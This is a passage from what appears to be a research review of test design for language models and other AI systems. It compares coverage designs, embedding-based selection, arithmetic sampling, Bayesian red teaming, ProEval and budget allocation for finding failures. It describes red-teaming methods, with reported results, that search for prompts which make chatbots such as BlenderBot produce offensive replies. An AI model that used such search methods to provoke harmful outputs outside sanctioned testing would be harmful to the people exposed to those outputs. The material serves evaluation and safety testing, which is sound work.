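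The study focused on questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and under each change applied alone. For the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of these questions failed under at least one combination of changes, although fewer than 0.6% of all the combined tests failed. A pairwise array of 25 tests found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Judging by the failure rates, 25 random combinations would find perhaps 45%, so even coverage probably helped. But using knowledge of where failures were likely helped more than covering the pairs. Starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68% of the vulnerable questions, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%.

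Of the questions that passed all 25 full-strength combinations, 11% to 14% still failed under another combination. In one case, slight blurring and a few wrong characters each left the answer correct, but together they changed it from "Black" to "Brown". This failure depended on four factors, the type and strength of each change, and a pairwise array includes a given four-way combination only by chance.

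### Mixing categories and numbers

Some features of a prompt are numerical, such as its length or how far into a long document a harmful request appears. A mixed design chooses categorical features with a covering array or at random, and numerical features with a Halton sequence, as Majumdar and colleagues did in their driving tests. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) combined covering arrays with an automated search for scenarios in which a simulated car breaks a formal safety requirement.

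The two parts of a mixed design can interfere with each other. Suppose the tester writes odd-numbered prompts in English and even-numbered ones in Spanish, and sets their length from the base-2 Halton coordinate. That coordinate is below 1/2 for every even number, so all the Spanish prompts would be short. The tester can avoid this by choosing the language at random or by giving it its own Halton coordinate.

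### What the list of factors leaves out

Covering arrays cannot reveal a failure that depends on a factor nobody listed. Language models can help write the list, and *Combinatorial Test Design Model Creation using Large Language Models* reports that they easily supply suitable factors and levels for common testing scenarios. They are less dependable for uncommon ones. In *REGATTA* (2026), three language models, prompted with four strategies, wrote 180 sets of 30 test scenarios for AI agents used in businesses. The average item on a checklist of requirements appeared in 34% of the sets, but 22 items, including consumer-protection disclosures and administrative duties, appeared in none. All four strategies covered the core topics of money laundering and privacy. Using several models or prompting strategies may therefore leave the same gaps.

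A tester with an existing set of prompts can label each one with its factor levels and count the missing combinations. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes such measures for any set of tests, including sets not designed for coverage. The count shows which listed combinations need new prompts, but not whether the list omits relevant combinations.

### Choosing from a pool by distance

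A tester who uses an embedding does not need a list of factors. The embedding gives every prompt in a pool a position, and the tester chooses prompts that lie far apart or that together represent the whole pool.

It may seem simpler to place Halton points directly in the embedding space and look for a prompt near each one. This fails because real texts fill so little of the space. Many embeddings have hundreds of coordinates and represent each text as a direction. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If the tester picks a direction uniformly at random in d dimensions, the expected similarity of the closest of N texts is at most

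√(2 ln N / d)

With 768 dimensions and a pool of a million prompts, this is 0.19, so even the closest prompt would usually have little to do with the chosen point.

The tester can instead choose among the prompts themselves, most commonly in one of these ways:

- Farthest-point selection repeatedly adds the prompt farthest from those already chosen.
- Clustering divides the pool into as many groups as there are tests and takes a typical prompt from each.
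- A determinantal point process draws a random set, with a probability proportional to the determinant of the table of similarities between its members. For two prompts with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². A pair with a similarity of 0.1 is therefore about ten times as likely as a pair with a similarity of 0.95.

These methods can pick very different prompts. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared selections from a pool of personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people that a language model is asked to adopt. One selection aimed to put as much of the pool as possible close to a chosen persona, much as clustering does. Another maximised the distance between the two closest chosen personas, which farthest-point selection does approximately.

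| Selection | Share of the pool close to a chosen persona | Distance between the closest two |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59% | 13.7 |
| Covering the pool | 90% | 10.5 |
| Keeping personas far apart | 0.5% | 21.0 |

Choosing personas that were far apart picked outliers that represented almost nobody else in the pool. In a pool of prompts, the outliers might be unusual attacks or garbled text. Selections that cover the pool remove repetition better. If half of a pool is variations on one jailbreak, 20 random prompts will include about ten of them, but taking one prompt from each of 20 clusters should include far fewer.

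A selection can only include kinds of prompts that are already in the pool. Moon and colleagues divided their embedding space into 1,024 cells, and the original pool occupied only 62% of them. When they had a language model write new personas for the empty cells, occupancy rose to 96.5%. Ordinary language could therefore fill most of the cells that the original pool had left empty.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes another way to deal with empty space. The method divides a neural network's learned coordinates into regions that hold equal shares of the data, then uses a covering array to choose combinations of regions. Every region then contains real examples, but rare kinds of input are grouped into large regions, so the tests cover them thinly.

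### Similar prompts, different behaviour

Embeddings mostly measure similarity of meaning, while the tester wants prompts that lead to different behaviour. Moon and colleagues compared the spread of 14 sets of personas with the spread of the responses they produced. The correlation was 0.40 on a task of finding new uses for everyday objects and 0.55 on a set of open-ended questions. The first correlation is too uncertain to rule out zero. On the everyday-objects task, personas chosen to be far apart scored 12.0 for originality and random ones scored 11.9, a difference well within the margin of error. The experiment measured creativity, so it does not show whether spread-out prompts find more failures than random ones.

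Two prompts can also mean the same thing and still produce different behaviour. Wan and Wang altered questions in ways that could turn a correct answer into a wrong one, yet two annotators judged that all 300 of the altered questions they checked had kept their meaning. Conversely, questions on unrelated topics can succeed through the same role-play trick. Wang and colleagues argue that embedding similarity may not capture meaningful differences between attack strategies, so they sort attacks by risk category and style instead. In *Curiosity-driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out that a few very dissimilar prompts can score well on diversity while missing most of the prompts that cause failures.

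Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) warn in *Persona Generators* that it is hard to tell real differences in meaning from differences in style, or from incoherence, using embedding-based measures.

Broadwater and Broadwater found that embeddings carry some information about failures, so choosing spread-out prompts should avoid some repetition, though probably not much. If distance were unrelated to behaviour, a spread-out selection would do as well as a random one on average, so the main danger is a selection full of meaningless outliers. The weak connection between distance and behaviour is a bigger problem for an adaptive search such as Bayesian red teaming, which relies on embeddings to predict the scores of untested prompts.

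### Turning coordinates into written prompts

A tester can also have a language model write a prompt to match each Halton point. Suppose one axis is the urgency of a request and the other is the user's technical knowledge. For the third Halton point, (3/4, 1/9), the tester might ask the model to write a fairly urgent request from someone who knows almost nothing about computers.

Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a similar method to create simulated users. They began with three programs for generating personas, one of which chose quasi-random positions on axes such as trust in institutions and had a language model turn them into descriptions. An automated search then rewrote the programs over 500 rounds to make the personas' questionnaire answers more varied. Most of the best programs used the quasi-random method. This is encouraging, but those programs also shared other changes,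 such as writing in the first person, and the researchers did not test the quasi-random step separately.

Evenly spread coordinates can produce answers that are much less evenly spread. Paglieri and colleagues measured how much of the answer space lay within a set distance of at least one persona, choosing the distance so that the same number of Sobol' points would cover about 99%. On new topics, 25 personas from the best program covered 82%, and 100 personas, with a correspondingly shorter distance, covered 59%. Language models can evidently distinguish a trusting person from a suspicious one but are less reliable with finer gradations, so a design with many closely spaced levels would have little benefit. A tester could reduce the loss of evenness by using a judge model to place each finished prompt on the axes, then rewriting any that land far from their target.

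The personas also helped find faults. In one trial, 25 of them reacted to a meal-delivery plan, and in another to an assistant for people moving to London. The researchers pooled the problems from all the methods and calculated the share each method had found.

| Source of the 25 personas | Meal delivery | Moving to London |
|---|---|---|
| Best program from the search | 77% | 79% |
| Program rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 to increase diversity | 74% | 74% |
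| Random choice from a dataset based on US demographics | 71% | 54% |

The problems included older customers who needed to order by landline and housemates with too little room in a shared fridge. The best program clearly beat random choice from the dataset on the London task, where American personas matched the users poorly. Its lead over the program rewritten by Claude could be due to chance on the first task, and the evidence for it is only suggestive on the second. A well-written request for diversity may therefore provide most of the benefit, and it is much simpler.

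Moon and colleagues' method for filling empty cells is another way to even out a generator's output. It keeps a list of the cells it has reached and picks one at random at each step, so common and rare kinds of text are equally likely to be picked. Reaching a rare cell for the first time is difficult and may take thousands of attempts. These attempts require calls to the generator but no tests of the target system, so they may be practical.

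### Arithmetic sampling

Arithmetic sampling, which Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2022) introduced, spreads samples over everything a language model might generate, in proportion to how likely the model is to generate it, without needing any axes.

Suppose a generator begins its prompts with "How" half the time, "Write" a quarter of the time and "Explain" a quarter of the time. We can assign "How" the interval from 0 to 0.5, "Write" 0.5 to 0.75, and "Explain" 0.75 to 1. We then divide each interval among the possible second words in proportion to their probabilities, and continue this way to the end of the text. Every complete text then has its own interval, whose length equals the text's probability, so any number between 0 and 1 selects one text.

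Ordinary sampling amounts to picking these numbers independently at random. Arithmetic sampling spaces N of them evenly and moves them all by the same random amount b, wrapping around at 1:

cᵢ = i / (N + 1) + b (mod 1)

Without the shift, four samples use the numbers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which produce two prompts beginning with "How", one with "Write" and one with "Explain". Four independent samples would include all three openings only 37.5% of the time. The shift gives every text the same chance of appearing as in ordinary sampling, so averages remain unbiased. Even spacing also limits repetition, because a text with a probability below 1/(N + 1) can appear at most once among N samples. The numbers could instead come from a one-parameter Halton sequence, so that the tester would not need to fix N in advance.

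In experiments on translation and summarisation, Vilnis and colleagues found that about 16 arithmetic samples halved the standard deviation of an estimated average score compared with independent sampling, which would need about 64 samples for the same precision. In *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024) had a model solve each school mathematics problem several times and combined the answers. Arithmetic sampling raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Neither group used arithmetic sampling to search for failures.

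The method's main weakness for choosing test prompts is that it treats texts as close when they share their opening words. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" may get neighbouring intervals, while "What is the best way to stop a program?" may be far from the first question even though it means much the same.

Arithmetic sampling also leaves the generator's output probabilities unchanged. If the generator rarely produces a certain kind of prompt, a small set of samples will probably miss that kind, however evenly the tester spaces them. To get unusual prompts, the tester has to change those probabilities, for instance by giving the generator a different specification for each test.

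## What have adaptive tests of language models started from, and what did they find?

Researchers who test language models adaptively have mostly started from random prompts, other models' results or cases written by hand. Their methods usually beat random testing, sometimes by a wide margin. The main studies show what adaptation and prior knowledge add, but not what even spacing would add, because they did not try an evenly spread start.

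### Fifty random prompts

Bayesian red teaming, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the closest early match to the two-phase procedure. They used it to test chatbots such as BlenderBot, the text model GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion, all now long out of date.

The tester starts with a pool of prompts. In the chatbot experiments, the pools held between 63,000 and a million prompts each. Some pools came from collections of conversations, and language models wrote the others. The method first tests 50 random prompts from the pool. A classifier scores how offensive each exchange is, from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counts as a failure. The method then fits a Gaussian process to the prompts' embeddings and scores, and uses it to choose the remaining tests in batches of ten.

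Lee and colleagues started every experiment with 50 random prompts. Their main experiments allowed 20,000 tests, so the random phase used 0.25% of the budget, far below the 10% that did best in Bossek and colleagues' experiments. Lee and colleagues did not test other numbers, so we can't tell from their results whether 50 was a good choice.

The results suggest that it hardly mattered which 50 prompts a run started from. On the largest pool, the failure rate over three runs had a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, or about four failures out of 2,060. It was also small on three of the other four pools, but on the fourth it was 1.44 points, or about 290 failures out of 2,280. If each run drew its own 50 prompts, 20,000 tests were usually enough to make up for an unlucky start.

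A campaign of 100 tests has much less time to recover from a poor start. In the largest pool, 0.8% of random prompts caused a failure, so a random sample of 50 would include at least one only a third of the time, and the search would usually have to start from near misses.

### How the search avoids repeating itself

To stop expected improvement from staying close to its first failure, Lee and colleagues changed it in two ways. They gave each prompt x the value

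f(x) − λ × (overlap between x and the failures found so far)

where f(x) is the classifier's score and the overlap counts shared words and word pairs. If the known failures become too repetitive, the software raises λ, which makes repetition more costly. If they become more varied than required, it lowers λ.

The second change puts a cap of 0 on the score that a new test has to beat. A new failure can then count as an improvement even if it is milder than the worst one found. This removes much of the incentive to keep looking for a slightly worse reply to the same kind of prompt.

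The method also selects spread-out points, but only once it has test results. Fitting a Gaussian process to thousands of results is slow, so the software fits it to at most 1,000, chosen by farthest-point selection. For each new batch, it takes the 200 most promising prompts and picks ten that differ from one another.

### A simple ranking did nearly as well

The table shows the share of 20,000 tests that made BlenderBot fail. "Most offensive first" means testing the prompts that the classifier scores as most offensive, without using any results from BlenderBot.

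| Pool | Prompts | Random | Adaptive search | Most offensive first | Adaptive search plus offensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Written by the model OPT | 500,000 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 conversations | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
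| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

The adaptive search found between 2 and 13 times as many failures as random testing. But the simple ranking found more failures than the adaptive search on three of the five pools, including more than three times as many on the OPT pool. Giving the Gaussian process the offensiveness score as an extra input produced the best or joint best result everywhere. In 5,000 tests on each of two chatbots based on GPT-3.5, the ranking caused failures in 85% and 41% of tests, compared with 76% and 40% for the plain adaptive search.

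Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment after removing offensive prompts from two pools, since those prompts are an obvious place to look for offensive replies. On the Bloom pool, the adaptive search with the extra score made BlenderBot fail in 6.4% of tests, compared with 3.1% for the ranking and 0.6% for random prompts. On ConvAI2, the search and the ranking both had a failure rate of 3.4%. Adaptation therefore seems to add most when prior knowledge is weak.

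The failure rates on the smaller pools are low partly because those pools contain few prompts that cause failures. If 1.1% of the 116,000 ConvAI2 prompts do, that is only about 1,280 prompts, so the failure rate over 20,000 tests cannot exceed 6.4%. The adaptive search found about two-thirds of these prompts.

A second version of the method avoids this limit by changing up to three words in each prompt. On the Bloom pool, it made BlenderBot fail in 39% of tests, or 41% with the offensiveness score, compared with 12% for the best earlier method. The paper's headline claim of more than three times as many failures comes from this comparison. The version that only picks prompts from the pool roughly matched the earlier method, which had the advantage of access to BlenderBot's replies to the whole pool from the start.

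BlenderBot replied harmlessly when asked what it would bring to a desert island. When one of the edits changed only the word "bring" to "grab", it said it would grab a gun and go to the nearest town.

The classifier also made many mistakes. Lee and colleagues had people judge 500 random tests from each of three methods on ConvAI2. For the editing version, the classifier flagged 224 tests, and people agreed with 131 (58%). People also found 55 failures the classifier missed. By their count, the editing version still had a large advantage, with failures in 37% of its tests compared with about 10% for each of the two earlier methods.

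### Starting from other models' results

A tester who already has results from similar models can skip random first tests. Huang and colleagues designed ProEval for this case. Instead of using a standard kernel, it learns from those results which prompts tend to fail together. This warm start lets the surrogate model make useful predictions before the tester runs any tests on the target system.

Suppose N earlier models, the source models, have all answered the same prompts, and yᵢ(x) is the score of model i on prompt x. ProEval's initial prediction m(x) is the average of these scores. The covariance between two prompts a and b is

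k(a, b) = Σᵢ (yᵢ(a) − m(a)) (yᵢ(b) − m(b)) / (N − 1)

Two prompts count as close if the same models fail both, regardless of their content. This avoids the problem that prompts with similar meanings can produce different behaviour.

In the invented example below, three source models have answered four prompts, and a new model has failed prompt 1. The last column gives the Gaussian process's predictions for the new model, assuming no noise.

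| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C | Prediction after the new model fails prompt 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Already tested |
| 2 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The result of one test determines all four predictions. With N source models, the covariances describe at most N − 1 independent patterns of failure, so a few tests can determine which mixture of those patterns fits the new model. This helps explain why ProEval sometimes needs only one or two tests to estimate a score to within a percentage point.

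All three source models passed prompt 4, so its variance is zero and the surrogate model predicts with certainty that the new model will pass too. Results on other prompts cannot change that prediction. A rule that tests uncertain prompts will never select prompt 4, so if the new model fails it, the campaign will miss the failure.

When no other model has answered the same prompts, ProEval uses a kernel on the prompts' embeddings. The tester can use the embeddings as they are or tune them on other models' results to move prompts with similar scores closer together.

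### Searching for failures with a learned prior

To look for failures, ProEval gives each untested prompt x the value

σₙ²(x) if μₙ(x) + β σₙ(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

where t is the failure threshold and β controls how cautious the rule is. With β = 0, it considers only prompts with a predicted chance of failure of at least 50%, and among those it tests the most uncertain one. Uncertainty falls near prompts that have already been tested, so the rule tends to move on after finding a failure, even if the next failure will be no worse.

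The rule depends heavily on the prior. In the driving example where the car passed all seven seeds, a model with a length-scale of 0.03 predicted a score of 0.25 in the middle of the gap, with a standard deviation of 0.20. That point would qualify for testing only if β were at least 2.25. Without earlier results to suggest where failures might be, no points would qualify under a cautious version of the rule.

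Huang and colleagues compared this search with random selection in campaigns of 100 tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pools resembled StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The table gives the results for untuned embeddings, since tuning made little difference.

| | StrategyQA, ProEval | StrategyQA, random | GSM8K, ProEval | GSM8K, random |
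|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that failed | 48% | 17.3% | 30% | 7% |
| Tests to first failure | 3.0 | 9.3 | 4.0 | 11.7 |
| Embedding diversity (0 to 1) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Evenness across topics | 72% | 68% | 76% | 67% |

ProEval found about three to four times as many failures as random search. Its lead in finding the first failure is probably somewhat exaggerated on StrategyQA, where random search took nine tests on average. At a failure rate of 17.3%, it should take about six.

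The failures ProEval found had more similar embeddings but were spread at least as evenly over topics. It may well still have found more kinds of failure, because 48 failures with some repetition can include more kinds than 17 varied ones.

Random selection uses neither the prior nor the results so far, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adaptation. A third method that spread its tests evenly over the embeddings would have helped to separate the effects of coverage, prior knowledge and adaptation.

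### Writing new prompts from likely failures

ProEval can also give its most promising prompts to a language model as examples and ask for new ones that follow the same pattern. On mathematics problems, 28% of the new prompts made Gemini 2.5 Flash fail, compared with 6% when the examples were picked at random from the pool and 7% when no examples were given.

The results on StrategyQA were less clear. The same method reached 40%, compared with 30% for prompts written without examples. A version that also assigned a topic to each new prompt, to increase variety, reached only 26% with untuned embeddings, although it did well on mathematics. The prompts written without examples were much more repetitive, so they may have repeatedly exploited a few weaknesses.

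Some of the apparent failures may be due to faulty questions. Huang and colleagues print one in which Peter is 40 and the reader has to work out Quinton's age. One condition makes Quinton 25.5 and another makes him about 13.3, so the problem has no answer. A search that rewards wrong answers can easily drift towards such questions.

The researchers checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that the model that wrote them had answered 90% correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got seven of the other eight wrong. But the sample also included questions written without examples, so it may understate the share of faulty questions among those designed to be hard.

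### How much of the gain comes from the prior?

The warm start's contribution is clearer in ProEval's other task, estimating the average score. Huang and colleagues estimated the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine benchmarks, testing 1% of the questions in each, or 7 to 20 questions. Averaging their results over the nine benchmarks gives the following errors.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
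|---|---|
| Random tests, no prior | 6.7 |
| Random tests, with other models' results as the prior | 2.7 |
| Tests chosen by ProEval, same prior | 1.5 |
| Tests chosen by ProEval, new benchmark, untuned embeddings | 7.1 |
| Tests chosen by ProEval, new benchmark, tuned embeddings | 7.3 |

The prior accounts for about three-quarters of the reduction in error from 6.7 to 1.5 points, and choosing the tests well accounts for the rest. These shares varied a lot between benchmarks. On a set of law questions, the prior alone reduced the error only from 6.3 to 4.8 points, and well-chosen tests reduced it further to 0.6.

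ProEval's advantage disappeared on new benchmarks, where no other model had answered the questions. Random sampling gave a better estimate on three of the nine benchmarks when ProEval used untuned embeddings, and on five when it used tuned ones. A safety benchmark called DICES strongly affects the averages, because ProEval was off by about 25 points there and random sampling by 10. ProEval was much better on some of the others, but a tester would not know in advance which kind a new benchmark was.

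For comparison, if the true failure rate were 10%, about 250 random tests would give an average error of 1.5 points, and about 12 would give an average error of 7 points. A good prior can therefore reduce error as much as random testing with more than twice the driving campaign's whole test budget, but on a new benchmark the prior gave roughly no benefit.

### When the earlier models are a poor guide

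Earlier results can also make an estimate worse, which researchers call negative transfer. When Huang and colleagues built the prior from different pairs of source models, the worst pairs gave errors on GSM8K up to 100 times as large as the best pairs did.

Negative transfer can happen even with ProEval's usual way of choosing source models. When the target was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, ProEval's estimate of its GSM8K failure rate was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. Gemma 3 12B had fallen outside the main group of models in an analysis of another benchmark, so its unusual pattern of mistakes was visible beforehand.

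ProEval tries to avoid this by grouping models according to the mistakes they make on other benchmarks and learning only from the target system's group. In 78 trials on six benchmarks, this gave an average error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.8 points when using every available model. The grouping method's error fell to 2.7 points when it gave no estimate for groups with fewer than three source models, which excluded 22% of trials.

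Choosing only the few most similar models did worse still, with average errors of about 5 points under two common similarity measures. With so few sources, one bad choice has a large effect. A tester who is unsure which earlier models to trust should probably use all of them and be ready to discard the prior if the target system behaves differently.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the estimate is unbiased if all models' scores come from the same Gaussian process, an assumption that fails for an unusual target system. Their bound on the error is informative only if source models outnumber questions. The experiments had at most 15 source models and at least 700 questions, so the theory guarantees little in practice.

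### Another language model as the surrogate

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, replaced the Gaussian process with a second language model. They wanted to estimate a target system's average error when questions are plentiful but correct answers are expensive.

They began by putting 50 random questions (five for the harder MMLU benchmark) and their correct answers in the second model's prompt as examples. The second model then predicted the answers to all the other questions. The method is more likely to test a question if the two models disagree on the answer or have low confidence in it, and it weights the results to correct for this uneven selection.

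The 50 examples are the initial design and the only data used to train the surrogate model, which is not updated afterwards because that would take too much computation. Later results therefore don't affect which questions look promising, and the tester could calculate every question's priority as soon as the first 50 answers arrived.

Across four simpler tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, the method reduced the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32% compared with random testing. Random testing would need about 47% more tests to match that. The surrogate could be much smaller than the target system; for example, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters usually worked well for testing one with 70 billion.

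The method stops helping when the surrogate is too inaccurate. On MMLU, Gemma 3 1B answered about 25% of questions correctly, the rate expected from guessing, and the tests it selected were no better than random ones. The small Llama model answered 42% correctly, but the tests it selected were also no better than random ones. In the hardest case, with 400 tests, the squared error was about 30% larger than with random testing.

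A stronger surrogate can fail for a different reason. Berrada and colleagues used the large Llama model to choose tests for itself, with the same 50 examples. The two copies always agreed, so the method could only target questions on which the model was unsure. On film reviews, the squared error after 400 tests was 3.4 times as large as with random testing. Choosing tests with the small Llama model did slightly better than random testing.

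The cause was wrong labels in the dataset. The large model confidently gave the right answer to some mislabelled reviews, so the method rarely selected them. When it did select one, the review counted as a serious error and received a large weight. The researchers inspected the 45 reviews with the largest apparent errors and found that 75% were mislabelled. The problem disappeared after they removed the 136 reviews with the largest apparent errors.

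A true mistake that both models make with confidence would be equally hard to find, which is a reason to choose a surrogate from a different family. On MMLU, Gemma 3 4B was generally a better guide to the Llama models than the small Llama model was. Gemma also answered more questions correctly, so the difference in family may not fully explain the result.

The method's one safeguard against shared blind spots is that every question keeps at least about a tenth of the chance it would have under random selection. This prevents any question from being ruled out completely, as prompt 4 was in the earlier example, but a campaign of 100 tests would still be unlikely to find a rare mistake that both models share.

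### Cases written by hand

Many red-teaming campaigns start from cases that people expect to cause failures. The Bot Adversarial Dialogue pool, which comes from conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots, gives a rough idea of how much this can help. On average, 50 random prompts from this pool would contain about 13 failures for BlenderBot, compared with fewer than one among 50 from the Bloom pool.

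A surrogate model can learn much more from 13 failures than from none. But these failures reflect what the people who wrote the prompts thought to try. The method can learn which of their ideas work and combine them with small edits, but little steers it towards a topic that nobody included.

Petri's written scenarios have the same strength and weakness. The auditor model's questions can lead to behaviour the scenario's author did not foresee, but the scenario still determines the subject. A full run uses every scenario, so they work more like a fixed test plan than the first phase of a longer search.

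Written scenarios could still serve as an initial design. The tester could score them all, then write variations on those that caused failures or near misses. ProEval's experiments with examples suggest that this would produce more failures than writing variations on random scenarios, at least for mathematics problems. Counting the missing feature combinations could help the tester find neglected subjects.

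### When should a warm start beat even coverage?

A warm start is most likely to help when testers have run the same tests on several earlier models that resemble the target system. This is common during development, when a company tests many versions of one model on the same prompts. A warm start is most useful when the budget is too small to learn much from scratch, or when the tester needs to find a failure quickly.

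Even coverage or random sampling is safer when the model is of a new kind, the prompts are new, or the aim is to find failures that earlier models did not have. Suppose the driving company knows from testing an earlier version of its software that low sun causes collisions. Repeating those tests is a good way to check whether an update fixed the problem. But if the update also made the car worse at handling high sun, the old results would direct the search away from the new failures.

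Random tests can also reveal that a prior is wrong. If earlier results predict a failure rate of 5% and the target system fails six of 20 random tests, the prior is almost certainly misleading, because at least six failures would occur in only about one in 3,000 campaigns if the true rate were 5%. Tests chosen using the prior are less suitable for this check, since the tester already expects many of them to fail.

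The check works only for large differences, because 20 random tests will usually miss a new kind of failure that affects 1% of prompts.

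## How should a small budget be divided, and what failure rate can be inferred?

A tester with a budget of 100 tests cannot use many of them for purely random checks, but often knows how the inputs divide into groups, such as topics or types of road, and can decide how many tests each group gets.

### Sharing tests among known groups

Suppose group g makes up a share W_g of real use, and inputs from it fail with probability p_g. If the tester runs at least one random test in every group, an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate is

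θ̂ = Σ W_g × (share of the tests in group g that failed)

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) lists three standard ways to divide the tests. Equal allocation gives every group the same number. Proportional allocation follows the shares W_g. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the variance of θ̂ as small as possible:

n_g = n × W_g σ_g / Σ W_h σ_h, with σ_g = √(p_g (1 − p_g))

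where n is the total number of tests and the sum runs over all groups h. A group gets more tests if it is common or if its results are hard to predict.

Suppose a chatbot handles 25 topics. Five common topics each make up 10% of use and have a 2% failure rate. Fifteen less common topics each make up 3% of use and have a 10% failure rate, and five rare topics each make up 1% and have a 50% failure rate. The overall failure rate is 8%. The table compares ways to divide 100 tests among the topics.

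| Allocation | Tests per common, middling and rare topic | Standard error of the failure rate | Average number of topics with a failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ignoring topics | Varies | 2.7 points | 6.8 |
| Proportional | 10, 3, 1 | 2.5 points | 7.5 |
| Equal | 4, 4, 4 | 2.4 points | 10.2 |
| Neyman | 6, 4, 2 | 2.3 points | 9.5 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate, and random testing would need about 139 tests to match it, but the other two allocations are nearly as precise. The choice matters more for finding failures, where equal allocation does best because it gives the rare, unreliable topics four tests each instead of one.

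Equal allocation requires the weights W_g. Without them, the tester might report the expected share of failed tests, 16.4%, as the failure rate, although the true rate is half that.

Neyman allocation also requires the failure rates, which the tester is trying to measure. Rough guesses are usually good enough. When failures are rare, σ_g is close to √p_g, so a topic with four times the failure rate of another topic of the same size gets only twice as many tests.

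### A comparison on 25 real groups

Saban compared how well proportional and equal allocation rank the 25 groups of benchmark tasks in FailureScope by how often a model failed in each. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the estimated ranking matches the true one and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Tests | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
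| Equal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With 25 tests or fewer, the results seem to depend entirely on how the tests are allocated. With 100 or more, equal allocation does slightly better, which Saban attributes to better coverage of the small groups.

The zeros probably exaggerate the difference. Saban attributes them to a minimum of three tests per group, which equal allocation cannot meet with 25 tests. But meeting that minimum in all 25 groups would take 75 tests, so proportional allocation cannot meet it everywhere either. With ten tests, it could give three tests to at most three groups, and the 0.94 may come from ranking only those few. Equal allocation still scores 0.88 with 50 tests, although two tests per group is also below the minimum. One test per group would normally give at least a weak positive correlation, so an exact zero may mean that the software could not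 compute a ranking.

The groups in this comparison also came from the results of all 18 models, including the one under test. When Saban built the groups without that model, proportional allocation with the three-test minimum scored only 0.33 at both 10 and 25 tests. At 50 tests it scored 0.81, compared with 0.34 for random selection and 0.64 for a sample balanced across the original benchmarks. At 100 tests the balanced sample scored 0.76, about level with proportional allocation at 0.74.

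Knowing the groups therefore helped most at around 50 tests. A tester with only 25 tests would probably do better to merge the 25 groups into about eight than to rank them on one test each.

### New inputs or repeated runs?

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester must also decide how many times to repeat each one. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass ten runs in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. The tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

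In a September 2026 study of hidden failures, Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 safety prompts five times each and then 150 times each. Their results show how many failures a few runs can miss.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
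| Prompts with a failure, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Five runs were enough to estimate the overall rate, but they missed about half of the prompts that could make Qwen fail and more than two-thirds of those that could make Gemma fail.

Some of these hidden failures may be mistakes by the judge model. Its verdicts matched a human's on 80% of 200 responses, and a prompt counted as failing if the judge flagged at least one of its 150 responses. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in a thousand, independently each time, about 14% of perfectly safe prompts would be counted as failing. That is close to the 16% of Qwen's apparently safe prompts that later failed. Gemma's figure was only 3.8%, so the judge's false-alarm rate on Gemma's responses must have been much lower than one in a thousand.

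Broadwater and Broadwater also trained a model on the five-run results to predict which apparently safe prompts deserved more runs. The top tenth of its ranking contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random tenth. Running each prompt in Qwen's top tenth 150 times still took about 74,000 responses.

With a budget of 100 runs, testing new prompts is usually better than repeating prompts. Suppose 90% of prompts never fail and 10% fail half the time, so the overall failure rate is 5%. The tester can run 100 prompts once each or 20 prompts five times each.

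| | 100 prompts, one run each | 20 prompts, five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.4% | 87% |
| Average number of failing prompts found | 5 | 1.9 |
| Standard error of the failure rate | 2.2 points | 3.7 points |

This holds generally for prompts drawn at random. With m prompts and r runs of each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

(variance of p between prompts) / m + (average of p(1 − p)) / (m r)

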